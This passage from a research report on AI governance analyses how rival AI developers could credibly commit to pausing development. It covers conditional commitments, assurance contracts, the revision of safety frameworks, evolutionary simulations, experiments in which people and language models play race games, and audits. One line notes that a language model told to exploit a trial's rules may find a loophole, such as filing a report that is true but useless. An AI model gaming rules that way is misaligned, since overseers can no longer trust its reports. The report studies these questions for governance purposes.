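Private information creates a further difficulty. Suppose A doesn't know whether B thinks an open race has a 40 or a 60 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If A binds itself to race, B will race too if it puts the risk at 40 per cent, but will give way if it puts the risk at 60 per cent. If A also puts the risk at 60 per cent, it does better to bind itself to race if it thinks B is more than 75 per cent likely to give way. But that would be a serious mistake if B in fact put the risk at 40 per cent, because both would then race.

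B could show A the test results that shaped its view, but A might also learn from them how to catch up, so B may refuse to share them unconditionally. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, propose commitments under which a party reveals private information only if the other has committed to respond in an agreed way. For example, B might disclose its results only to a rival already bound to join a pause if they show a serious danger. They prove that, under certain conditions, such commitments can lead, without a mediator, to outcomes that are efficient given everything the parties know. An earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), includes cases in which conditional disclosure achieves full cooperation but unconditional disclosure can't.

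Commitments that cover only actions, and not the disclosure of information, are weaker. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) shows that when parties have private information, conditional commitments can achieve only outcomes in which each party has an incentive to reveal the truth. Disclosure avoids that limit only if the other side can verify the information. A developer can show a rival its test results, but not its directors' true opinion of the danger. The proposal also works best between computer programs that can read each other. Companies would probably need an intermediary, and Sun and colleagues warn that parties can bribe an intermediary to misreport when nobody else can prove that it cheated.

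### Contracts that wait for enough signatures

An assurance contract binds each party only once enough others have signed, as when a crowdfunding site charges donors only if a project reaches its target. It keeps developers from each waiting for the other to pause, because it depends only on who has signed, and anyone can sign first without risk. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that signs gets a payoff of 2.5 if its rival signs too. If its rival doesn't sign, the contract never takes effect, and the developer gets 1.0, the same as if it had refused.

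A developer can't lose by signing in this game, but it gains nothing if its rival refuses, so both may leave the contract unsigned. The economist Alexander Tabarrok suggested that an organizer pay those who signed if the contract fails. With a payment of 0.1, a developer gets 1.1 by signing alone and 1.0 by refusing, so signing is better whatever its rival does. If both developers understand this, both sign and the organizer pays nothing. In chicken, though, a developer that expects its rival to give way hopes for 3.2, so a payment of 0.1 won't persuade it to sign for 2.5.

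With more than two developers, the contract must specify how many signatures are enough. If there are five developers and four signatures suffice, each would prefer to be the one that doesn't sign and stays free to race. If all five must sign, any one of them can block the pause. Treaties have tried both approaches. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, which Gan cites as a precedent, took effect once eleven countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of those chemicals had ratified it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires 44 named countries to ratify it. It opened for signature in 1996 and has not taken effect.

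For AI, the number of companies that have signed would be a poor trigger, since five small developers could satisfy it while the leading developer carried on. A better trigger would require specific developers to sign, namely those whose absence would defeat the purpose, or require signatories to hold a certain share of the computing power used for training. Even then, the contract only starts a pause, and the signatories still need a way to detect and punish a breach.

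### Binding before the facts are known

A developer that commits early does so with less information. Suppose two developers agree to a joint pause that is worth 2.5 to each after an expected cost of 0.2. If there is a 25 per cent chance that the cost turns out to be 2.0, the pause would then be worth only 0.7, less than the 1.0 from an open race. The agreement is worth 2.05 on average if neither party can leave, and 2.125 if they can return to an open race when the cost proves high.

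An exit clause that takes effect immediately would destroy the agreement, because each developer would use it to get a payoff of 3.2 while the other was still paused. If the notice period is long enough for the rival to restart, leaving leads to an open race, which is worth 1.0. A developer then leaves if the pause is worth 0.7 to it and stays if the pause is worth 2.5. It has no reason to lie about what the pause is worth to it, so nobody has to verify this. In a game of chicken, however, the rival would rather stay paused than join an open race, so a developer that leaves gets 3.2 even with the notice period.

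Renegotiation can weaken an agreement too. After a breach, both sides would gain by returning to the joint pause instead of carrying out the threatened race. A developer that foresees this can breach, benefit from its lead for a while and then propose resuming the pause. To prevent this, the parties could allow changes to thresholds by mutual consent but rule out forgiving a past breach unless the offender first gives up its lead.

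Some promises are impossible to keep from the start, and the developer can't know which. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies a laboratory that promises to keep the monthly hazard of catastrophe below a ceiling. The laboratory also promises that no step in capability will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival can't overtake it. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research turns out to be.

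In Gan's scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months, so the laboratory has 30 months in all. Without any protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times. If the laboratory put all its computing power into this research, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes, and the whole task would take 17.2 months. If research is less than 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can keep both promises.

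Gan also finds a plan that works if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as he assumes. The laboratory spends the first year entirely on safety. Because its computing power quadruples in that year, the laboratory can then follow its original development schedule with one-eighth of that power instead of half, and devote the rest to safety. Customers receive nothing until month 30, and over five years they lose 13 per cent of the value of the service. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 per cent. If research is between 0.57 and 0.69 times as productive as he assumes, Gan can't say whether any plan would succeed.

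The laboratory could instead make a commitment about something it directly controls, such as the share of its computing power that goes to each kind of research. It could then predict its dates but not its risk. One such rule in Gan's scenario limits capability research to 7.7 per cent of computing power and gives safety research 25 per cent. If that safety research achieved nothing, the rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory would spend longer operating dangerous models.

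The scenario rests on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan assumes that the laboratory obeys its rule. Still, his calculation shows that a developer making a careful early pledge should state how productive it expects safety research to be, and which promise it will drop if that estimate is wrong. If research is half as productive as Gan assumes, keeping to the ceiling requires a delay of 25 months instead of 12. A developer that hasn't decided in advance will have to choose between its promises while a rival catches up.

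### Four ways to pause together

Alaga and Schuett set out four versions of coordinated pausing, which differ in what binds the developers beforehand.

| Version | What binds developers | Who monitors | Who decides when to resume | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Mainly whistleblowers | Each developer | A profitable model can outweigh reputation |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with penalties | The other developers | The developers together | A developer may pay the penalty and continue |
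| Mutual auditor | Contracts with one auditor | The auditor | The auditor | Developers may not trust one body with so much power |
| Legal requirement | Law, backed by fines | A regulator | The regulator | Laws take time, and companies may weaken them |

Under voluntary pausing, each developer decides alone when to restart, so the pause is likely to last only as long as the least patient developer allows. Alaga and Schuett expect the other developers to want to resume before the one whose model caused the alarm. The contract in the second version doesn't fully solve this, because courts in many countries will rarely force a company to do what it promised and will order it to pay damages instead.

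Alaga and Schuett consider the mutual auditor especially promising as a balance between what would work and what developers might accept. They also think the law should eventually require pausing. The auditor's contracts could avoid the circular waiting described above. Each developer would promise the auditor to pause when told, so none would have to wait for another to pause first. The developers could add an assurance clause, under which no contract would take effect until the main competitors had signed.

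False alarms are a danger in every version. Alaga and Schuett note that a leading developer, as well as a trailing one, might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors. They also warn that developers could keep improving their methods on small models during a pause, then make a sudden leap when it ends. A pause defined only by the size of training runs would still allow this.

They also recommend that developers keep themselves free to pause by not promising release dates.

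### How binding early pledges have been

Anthropic's original pledge to pause, read literally, was unconditional. Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

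The argument is a good reason not to make an unconditional pledge, but it applied just as much when Anthropic made one. Critics could fairly ask what good the pledge had been if it lapsed once competition made it hard to keep. Chris Painter of METR, a group that tests AI systems, found the change understandable but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger might build up gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. A conditional pledge could have met Anthropic's concern while keeping a fixed threshold.

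OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 includes an exception that lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions make the exception easier to check than an unannounced change of policy.

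OpenAI's clause lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases an unsafe system. The rival may lose little when this happens, whereas a developer that breaks a conditional pause loses the benefit of its rival's restraint. If every company had such a clause, one careless release could free all of them to relax their safeguards. Each could argue that the danger already existed and that its own change added little. OpenAI judges whether the conditions are met, so an outside judge would make the clause considerably stronger.

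In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) studied how often developers change their commitments without saying so. He collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks, along with each company's own account of what it had changed. He compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, tracing 710 instances of individual commitments. A change counted as material if it affected a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequences. For each material change, he asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

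Companies had published such an account for eight of the twelve revisions. Zhu calls a change partly announced if the account mentions the commitment or the group it belongs to, but not what happened to the commitment.

| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Announced | Partly announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 35 | 32 | 12 |
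| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 28 | 31 | 27 |
| OpenAI, beta to version 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 14 | 10 | 3 |
| All eight revisions | 392 | 187 | 54 | 151 | 140 | 134 | 118 |

Readers of the companies' accounts could fully identify 140 of the 392 changes (36 per cent). The companies did not fully announce 70 per cent of weakenings, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral commitments in version 3.0, but didn't mention dropping a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. In its earlier move from version 2.0 to 3.0, Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but it also removed the example "2x" from a threshold for accelerating research. xAI published no account of any of its four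 revisions.

Zhu's counts have limits. He used Claude models for both the first round of coding and the checks, and no other person coded the changes independently. The checks agreed well on whether commitments had become weaker, but less well on whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. The counts give dropping a pledge to pause the same weight as deleting an item from a list. A weakening also isn't a breach in itself, because a company can revise a policy openly and for good reasons.

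The counts matter for an agreement between rivals mainly because conditional commitments depend on reading the other side correctly. If developer A promises to keep its safeguards as long as developer B's policy requires the same, A may not notice when the condition fails if it relies on B's announcements. Marked-up copies that show every edit would help. Anthropic published them for five of its seven revisions, though not for version 3.0. Zhu traced only one of those five revisions in full, from 3.0 to 3.1. The marked-up copy showed all five material changes, two of which Anthropic's other notes did not mention.

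Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change to their safety pledges and say whether it strengthens or weakens them. California already requires a justification within 30 days, and the EU's code of practice asks for a changelog, but a company can satisfy either with a general description. A published list would let rivals, customers and regulators respond at once, which would discourage companies from weakening their pledges but not prevent it.

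### Questions to put to an early commitment

1. What will each rival do once it learns of the commitment? The analyst should work this out for both a prisoner's dilemma and chicken, since a pledge that is safe in one can backfire in the other.
2. Which part of the commitment would the developer keep anyway, and which part goes against its interest? Only the second part needs a penalty, and the penalty must exceed the temptation.
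3. Can the developer change the commitment alone? If so, how much notice must it give, and would its rivals have time to respond?
4. If the commitment is conditional, does the condition refer to something that can happen first, such as a signature or a date? Who decides whether the condition has been met?
5. What happens if two developers make the same commitment in the same week without knowing it?
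6. Which unknown fact could make the commitment impossible to keep, and which promise gives way if that happens?
7. Has the developer signed anything else, such as a delivery contract, that would punish it for keeping its word?

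## Trying the rules out on simulated developers, people and language models

An analyst can answer all of these questions on paper and still misjudge what developers will do. They may never reach the equilibrium the analyst expects, or may settle on a worse one. They also learn from each other, make mistakes and hold grudges. Researchers have looked for such problems by running AI races with simulated developers, with people and with language models.

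### How a rule can pass the equilibrium test and still fail

Suppose two developers have signed Gan's agreement, which has a 12-month response window, and each privately decides whether to pause. Even with monitoring, it is still an equilibrium for both to race, so each developer's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to pause.

| Monitoring (findings a month) | Payoff from secretly racing if the rival pauses | Payoff from pausing if the rival secretly races | Confidence in the rival needed to pause |
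|---|---|---|---|
| 0.032 | 2.50 | 0.73 | 100% |
| 0.040 | 2.36 | 0.75 | 64% |
| 0.046 | 2.27 | 0.77 | 50% |
| 0.056 | 2.12 | 0.80 | 35% |

In every row, the payoff is 2.5 if both developers pause and 1.0 if both race. At 0.032, the lowest rate that deters a breach, any doubt that the rival will pause makes racing the better choice. At 0.046, a developer that thinks its rival equally likely to pause or race does about as well either way. At any higher rate, pausing is the better choice at those even odds, which game theorists call being risk-dominant. Parties that want an agreement to survive ordinary doubt should therefore aim for a rate well above the minimum needed for deterrence, which is still feasible in this example.

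Mistakes cause a different problem, because a sensible rule can turn one accident into repeated racing that neither developer wants. Suppose each developer does whatever its rival did last month, and one races by accident in March. Its rival races in April, the first developer races again in May, and they keep alternating until one makes another mistake or they agree to stop.

### Simulated developers that copy success

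In evolutionary game theory, players imitate one another instead of calculating carefully. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) simulates 100 developers that race in pairs. In each round, working safely costs a developer 1 and advances it one step, while working unsafely costs nothing and advances it 1.5 steps. The two also share a market worth 4 per round in proportion to their speed. The first to complete 100 steps wins a prize of 10,000, split if they tie. An unsafe winner loses everything with probability p.

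The average payoffs per round are:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Always unsafe** | (1 − p) × 152.4 | (1 − p) × 77 |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when p is above about 34 per cent, but safe conduct is risk-dominant only when p is above about 78 per cent. Between these values, unsafe conduct tends to spread even though both developers would earn more if both were safe.

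It spreads because developers compare their earnings and copy those who do better, much like the auditors in the simulation by Bova and colleagues. A developer copies another with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is the other's payoff minus its own and β measures how strongly success attracts imitators. With β at 1, the chance is 50 per cent when they earn the same, 73 per cent when the other earns 1 more, and over 99 per cent when it earns 5 more. Now and then a developer tries a strategy at random. Most such experiments die out, but occasionally one takes over the whole population. Han and colleagues report the share of time that the population spends on each strategy.

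They then let any developer sign a commitment to work safely, which takes effect only if its rival signs too. There are five strategies:

| Strategy | Signs? | If the rival signs | If the rival refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committer | Yes | Safe | Unsafe |
| Punisher | Yes | Safe, and punishes a rival that cheats | Unsafe |
| Dishonest racer | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Honest racer | No | Unsafe | Unsafe |
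| Safe outsider | No | Safe | Safe |

Only the dishonest racer risks punishment, because the honest racer never promised anything. But a punisher also races when its rival refuses to sign, which lowers the honest racer's payoff. At a disaster risk of 60 per cent, an honest racer earns 61 against a safe outsider and only 31 against a punisher. Two punishers earn 51 each, minus a small amount for signing. The punisher's strategy is the conditional commitment described in the previous section, and it works here for the same reason.

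Han and colleagues find that honest racers prevail when the risk is low, punishers when it is in the lower part of the middle range, and safe outsiders when it is high. They compare this with a rule of punishing all unsafe conduct, whether or not the developer has promised to be safe. If punishing greatly reduces the target's payoff but barely reduces the punisher's, that rule also suppresses unsafe development at low risk, where the developers would earn more by racing. If punishing greatly reduces the punisher's own payoff, unsafe conduct remains common in much of the middle range. Voluntary commitments reduce both problems.

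Punishment cuts the cheater's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. In one version it also cuts the punisher's speed from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher stays ahead. In another, the punisher's speed falls from 1 to 0, and dishonest racers then survive in the population. Results are similar when an outside institution punishes the cheater, but a smaller penalty, which cuts the cheater's speed by only 0.5, is less effective in the middle range.

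Two assumptions limit how far these results apply to AI safety. First, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, so Han and colleagues can count unsafe development as desirable at a disaster risk of 30 per cent. If the disaster also harmed the public, failing to punish honest racers at that risk would be a serious flaw. Second, every breach is detected, so the simulation tests whether punishment deters known cheaters but doesn't address the harder question of whether anyone would find them.

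### People in the same kind of race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put people in the developers' place. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant ran a company that raced against one other, and in every round both chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. As in the simulation, safe development advanced a company by one step and unsafe development by 1.5. The points for each round were:

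| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The company that was ahead won 100 points, or the two split them if they were tied. A winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out all its points. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which it had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment. For example, a winner that had been unsafe in a third of the rounds under the 60 per cent maximum had a 20 per cent chance of losing everything.

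Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *Humans Are More Diverse* and found that participants chose safe development 44 per cent of the time in the first five rounds. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose safe development more often under the 90 per cent maximum than under the 60 per cent one, but they found no difference. A separate test of each person's appetite for risk also did not predict how they would play.

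The payoffs may explain why the maximum setback risk mattered so little. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and a player's rival is always safe. If the player is always safe too, they tie and the player gets 59 points. Being unsafe just once wins the player the race and 110.4 points, with a setback risk of only one-ninth of the maximum. Allowing for that risk, the expected score is 103 points when the maximum is 60 per cent and 99 when it is 90 per cent. Raising the penalty for being unsafe in every round therefore barely reduces the temptation to be unsafe once, and the same could happen in an agreement whose penalties grow with the number of breaches.

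Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent treatment after seeing how the first participants behaved. People took more risks there, by about a third of a standard deviation. (One caption in the paper states the opposite, but the regressions and the discussion agree on this direction.)

The other findings come from unplanned analyses. The rival's last move was the best predictor of an unsafe choice, with the odds about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe. People who started with unsafe choices also tended to keep making them. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 26 per cent lower for each step a player was ahead. But if the player had just been unsafe, the estimated odds rose slightly with each step ahead.

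These results both support and contradict the theory. People answered a rival's unsafe move with their own, which makes a threat to resume racing more believable. It also means that one breach, or one false alarm, could set off a long exchange of unsafe moves. But the evolutionary model of this race, in its standard setting, predicts that players choose unsafely 99 per cent of the time when the maximum is 10 per cent, 98 per cent of the time when it is 60 per cent, and 2 per cent of the time when it is 90 per cent. People's unsafe choices showed no such drop. To fit their behaviour, Fernández Domingos and Han had to set β at 0.01, which makes imitation close to random, since a player is only 52 per cent likely to copy someone who earns 10 points more.

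Participants could see their rival's past moves, progress and accumulated risk. They could not make promises, hide a breach or pay for an inspection, so the experiment is about racing without an agreement.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues gave this race to seven language models, from small ones such as GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 5, each playing against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 17 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 per cent, Claude Opus 5 33 per cent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 per cent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. People made unsafe choices 56 per cent of the time, close to the rate for GPT-5.4-nano.

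That match is misleading. When Pham and colleagues sorted all the players by their sequence of moves, they found eleven common patterns, and people used all of them. Three patterns accounted for 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games, and Claude Opus 5 never used more than two. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but 52 per cent of its games fitted none of the patterns.

The models also responded to risk in very different ways. For five of them, Pham and colleagues report the percentage of unsafe choices at each maximum risk:

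| | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99.2 | 98.0 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3 | 15.1 | 14.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100.0 | 72.3 | 53.9 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7 | 49.6 | 56.7 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 83.8 | 70.8 | 62.6 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100.0 | 80.1 | 69.9 |

Claude Opus 5 responded to risk more sharply than these five. Nearly all its decisions were unsafe at the lowest risk and almost none were at the highest, as the evolutionary model predicts. But its overall rate of 33 per cent unsafe decisions suggests that it also played safe most of the time at the 60 per cent maximum, where the model predicts almost constant unsafe play.

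Among the models tested with different descriptions of the company's executive, switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-seeking one raised the share of unsafe choices by between 50.5 and 98.3 percentage points. A researcher who asks a model to play "an ambitious chief executive" may therefore learn mostly how that model responds to the word "ambitious".

A model can also give a valid answer without following the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent. When they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the model's choices depended on which letter stood for which action. Larger models may do much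 better, but confirming that would require running the same test on them.

Races among three to five companies used only the two smallest GPT models:

| Model | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16.2% unsafe | 26.8% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.7% unsafe | 87.0% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as companies joined. This is only weak evidence against the theoretical worry that more competitors mean more danger, because the payoffs and prompt length also changed with the number of companies.

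### Five mechanisms on 1,535 scenarios

None of these races let language models make agreements. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closer in *GT-HARMBENCH*, which uses GPT-5.1 to turn entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short dilemmas, each with the structure of a known game. In one, two companies choose between finishing their safety work and rushing out a system to run power grids. Across 15 models, the two sides chose the actions with the highest combined payoff in 61 per cent of all scenarios and 47 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas.

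Cobben and colleagues then added a few sentences to each scenario to represent one of five mechanisms and tested six models. Without a mechanism, these models reached the best joint outcome 62 per cent of the time.

| Mechanism | What the added text states | Change in best joint outcomes | Change in equilibrium play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | A respected outsider privately recommends the cooperative action | +31 points | −2 points |
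| Penalties | Both parties have signed a contract and pay if they deviate | Between +3 and +31 | −2 |
| Side payments | The other party will pay for cooperation | Between +3 and +31 | −5 |
| Messages | The other party says it will cooperate | Between +3 and +31 | +8 |
| Binding contract | The other party is legally bound to cooperate | +3 | +10 |

This test does not show that developers need mediators more than contracts, because its contract binds only the other party. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player whose rival has to cooperate gains by defecting, so theory predicts a poor result. In chicken, each model was told that the other side had to give way, and crashes, in which neither side gives way, rose from 6 to 38 per cent of scenarios. Those crashes could not have happened if both contracts had been binding. Messages had a similar effect, raising crashes to 26 per cent.

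The mediator text recommends the right answer, so its success may show that models follow expert advice rather than that a mediator could keep two suspicious companies to an agreement. The penalty text is closest to a real safety agreement because it binds both sides. But it treats detection as certain and doesn't give the size of the penalty, so it can't help anyone choose a monitoring rate or a fine.

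The choice of model mattered as much as the choice of mechanism. In prisoner's dilemmas without any mechanism, two copies of Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated 98 per cent of the time, while two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast did so 2 per cent of the time. The way the games were presented also mattered. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, the best joint outcome became 10.6 percentage points less common in prisoner's dilemmas and chicken. When they removed the stories and left only the numbers, the models played the equilibrium in 91 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas. Company boards see both the story and the numbers, and it is unclear which version of the test resembles their decisions.

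### What carries over to a company with billions at stake

| Method | Useful for | Main obstacle to applying it to AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium analysis | Finding who gains by breaking a rule, and what would deter them | Players may expect the wrong thing or make mistakes |
| Evolutionary simulation | Finding which strategies spread when players copy success | A handful of developers get few chances to learn by imitation |
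| Experiments with people | Seeing retaliation, confusion and grudges | Strangers play for small sums, without boards, lawyers or investors |
| Language models | Trying many versions of a rule cheaply | Results depend on the model, the wording and the assigned character |

Experiments with people give the best evidence on how a dispute starts and spreads, because company leaders also react to what rivals did last. They are much weaker evidence of how often a company would cheat. A board can spend months considering a breach that may be worth billions, which could make it more careful or much more tempted than an online participant.

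Language models are poor substitutes for those participants. Their responses vary less within each model and far more between models, and a model that matches the human average may still respond to a rival differently from people. A thousand runs of one model are closer to repeated interviews with one unusual person than to a survey of a thousand people. Language models are better evidence about AI systems that advise companies, the role in which Cobben and colleagues tested them.

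### A trial with a breaker, a liar and an early committer

None of these studies combines promises, hidden breaches and imperfect inspection. A trial that combined them could use the payoffs of the running example. Two players sign an agreement to pause. In every round, each player privately learns whether its model has crossed a danger threshold, files a report, and chooses to pause or secretly race. A random draw then decides whether inspectors find a breach, and in some rounds they wrongly accuse a player who complied. Both players see the finding and decide how to respond. The race ends after a random round, so neither player can plan a breach for the last one.

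The trial should put three kinds of misconduct to the test, each under two versions of the rules for which theory predicts different results:

| Misconduct | Weaker rule | Stronger rule | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret breach | 20% chance of discovery: a breach pays 2.76, complying 2.5 | 50% chance: a breach pays 2.1 | Breaches are as common under the stronger rule |
| False report | Only the reporting party pauses: honesty pays 0.6, lying 1.0 | Both pause: honesty pays 2.5, lying 1.0 | Players still hide results when honesty pays more |
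| Early commitment to race, with chicken payoffs | The pledge binds at once | Players can withdraw pledges for one round | Players on both sides keep their pledges and race |

Each kind of misconduct needs two sorts of session. In one, people are free to breach, lie or commit early, which shows how often they do so under the rules. In the other, a computer plays the offender from a fixed script, for example by pausing for three rounds and then racing in secret. This shows how quickly honest players notice and whether they punish too little or too much. The organizers should tell everyone that some rivals are programs, without saying which.

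To measure how long grudges last, the organizers can schedule a false alarm in round six and count the rounds until both players pause again. If they never do, the rule has failed, even if it deters every breach.

The number of pairs matters more than the number of decisions, because two players' choices in one race depend on each other. A trial needs about 93 pairs for each version of the rules to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the breach rate from 50 to 30 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the same proportion of people leave early as in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, the organizers will need to recruit about 260 people per version. They should publish their predictions beforehand and check that participants can both repeat the rules and work out a payoff.

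Organizers can try the instructions and rules on language models before recruiting people. If swapping two labels or reordering the options changes a model's choices, the organizers should check whether the instructions are ambiguous. A model told to exploit the rules may also find a loophole, such as being allowed to submit a report that is true but useless.

Finally, some sessions should offer ten times the usual prize. If players breach more often for £50 than for £5, the detection rate that was enough at £5 is probably too low to deter a company.

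## Gathering evidence of compliance inside a developer

A trial can show how likely discovery must be before people stop cheating, but not how likely discovery is at a real company. In the running example, the parties need 0.032 true findings a month at the start of the pause. Seven instruments could produce these findings, and the access they require ranges from reading public documents to inspecting a whole laboratory.

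### Published documents

Developers choose what to include in their safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report how they use computing power internally. They also want developers to publish how long their internal models work without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Developers would report benchmark results after each major update of an internal model, or every 90 days if that came sooner.

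A developer can share documents without revealing many secrets because it decides what goes into them. For the same reason, a rival can't expect to find evidence of a secret training run in them.

Researchers have nevertheless used documents to score companies. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed rubric for eight commitments from 2023 and applied it to what 16 companies had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52 per cent, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83 per cent. For the security of model weights (the trained numbers a thief would need to copy a model), the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

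A zero means that a company published no evidence, not that it left its weights unprotected. Suppose 80 per cent of companies keep a commitment, and 30 per cent of those publish evidence of it. Of the companies that break the commitment, 5 per cent publish something that looks like evidence. The chance that a silent company is in breach is then

0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 25 per cent,

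barely more than the 20 per cent for companies in general. If the law required disclosure and 95 per cent of compliant companies obeyed, the same silence would mean an 83 per cent chance of a breach. Silence is therefore much stronger evidence once honest companies have little excuse for it.

Two later indexes score developers' safety practices and openness, but neither tests whether a developer kept a particular promise. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had experts grade eight companies' safety practices for its AI Safety Index of December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got C+, Google DeepMind got C, and the other five got grades in the D range. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored companies out of 100 for openness. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, though the index had also changed its questions and added companies.

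### Audits and how much they assure

Auditors can look beyond the documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, they see more non-public information, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole. The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

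Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues judge that neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. This matters for an agreement between rivals because a secret breach is a deception. Today's audits are better at finding honest mistakes and poor procedures than at finding deception, but they still make cheating harder because a developer has to keep its story consistent in front of experts.

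Auditors depend on the company they review for non-public evidence. When the evaluation group METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, Anthropic supplied all of METR's non-public evidence, which consisted of existing internal materials, written answers and interviews with key employees.

An audit's conclusions can also become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its models and software, according to Brundage and colleagues. They want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions fail. They propose periodic in-depth reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, and continuous automated monitoring of things that change quickly.

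An auditor can also leak what it learns. METR reported two of its own security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole an access key for public models, and in the other they probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

### Compliance reviews

A compliance review is narrower than an audit because it checks only whether the company did what its own safety framework requires. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sets out options for who conducts the review, what the reviewers see, how they judge compliance, what they publish, how the company uses the findings, and when reviews take place. For each, it suggests a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach.

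A review of whether a company follows its own safety framework can show that it skipped a test or ignored a threshold. But the reviewers don't judge the framework itself, and companies can rewrite their frameworks, sometimes without announcing every change. Vague wording, such as a requirement for "adequate" safeguards, can also lead reviewers to miss real violations or report false ones. Homewood and colleagues list leaks, expense and damage to reputation among the drawbacks of these reviews.

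Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party for an annual compliance audit. If the date is predictable, a developer can begin a secret run as soon as the auditors leave and have twelve months before they return. That is the whole response window at the start of Gan's pause, so even skilled auditors would return too late.

Unannounced reviews do much better. Suppose reviewers arrive at random, once a year on average, and find half of the breaches that are under way. They then make

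1/12 × 1/2 ≈ 0.042 findings a month,

which is above the required 0.032. The dates have to be truly random, with no fixed yearly quota that tells the developer when the last visit is over.

### What embedded evaluators can see

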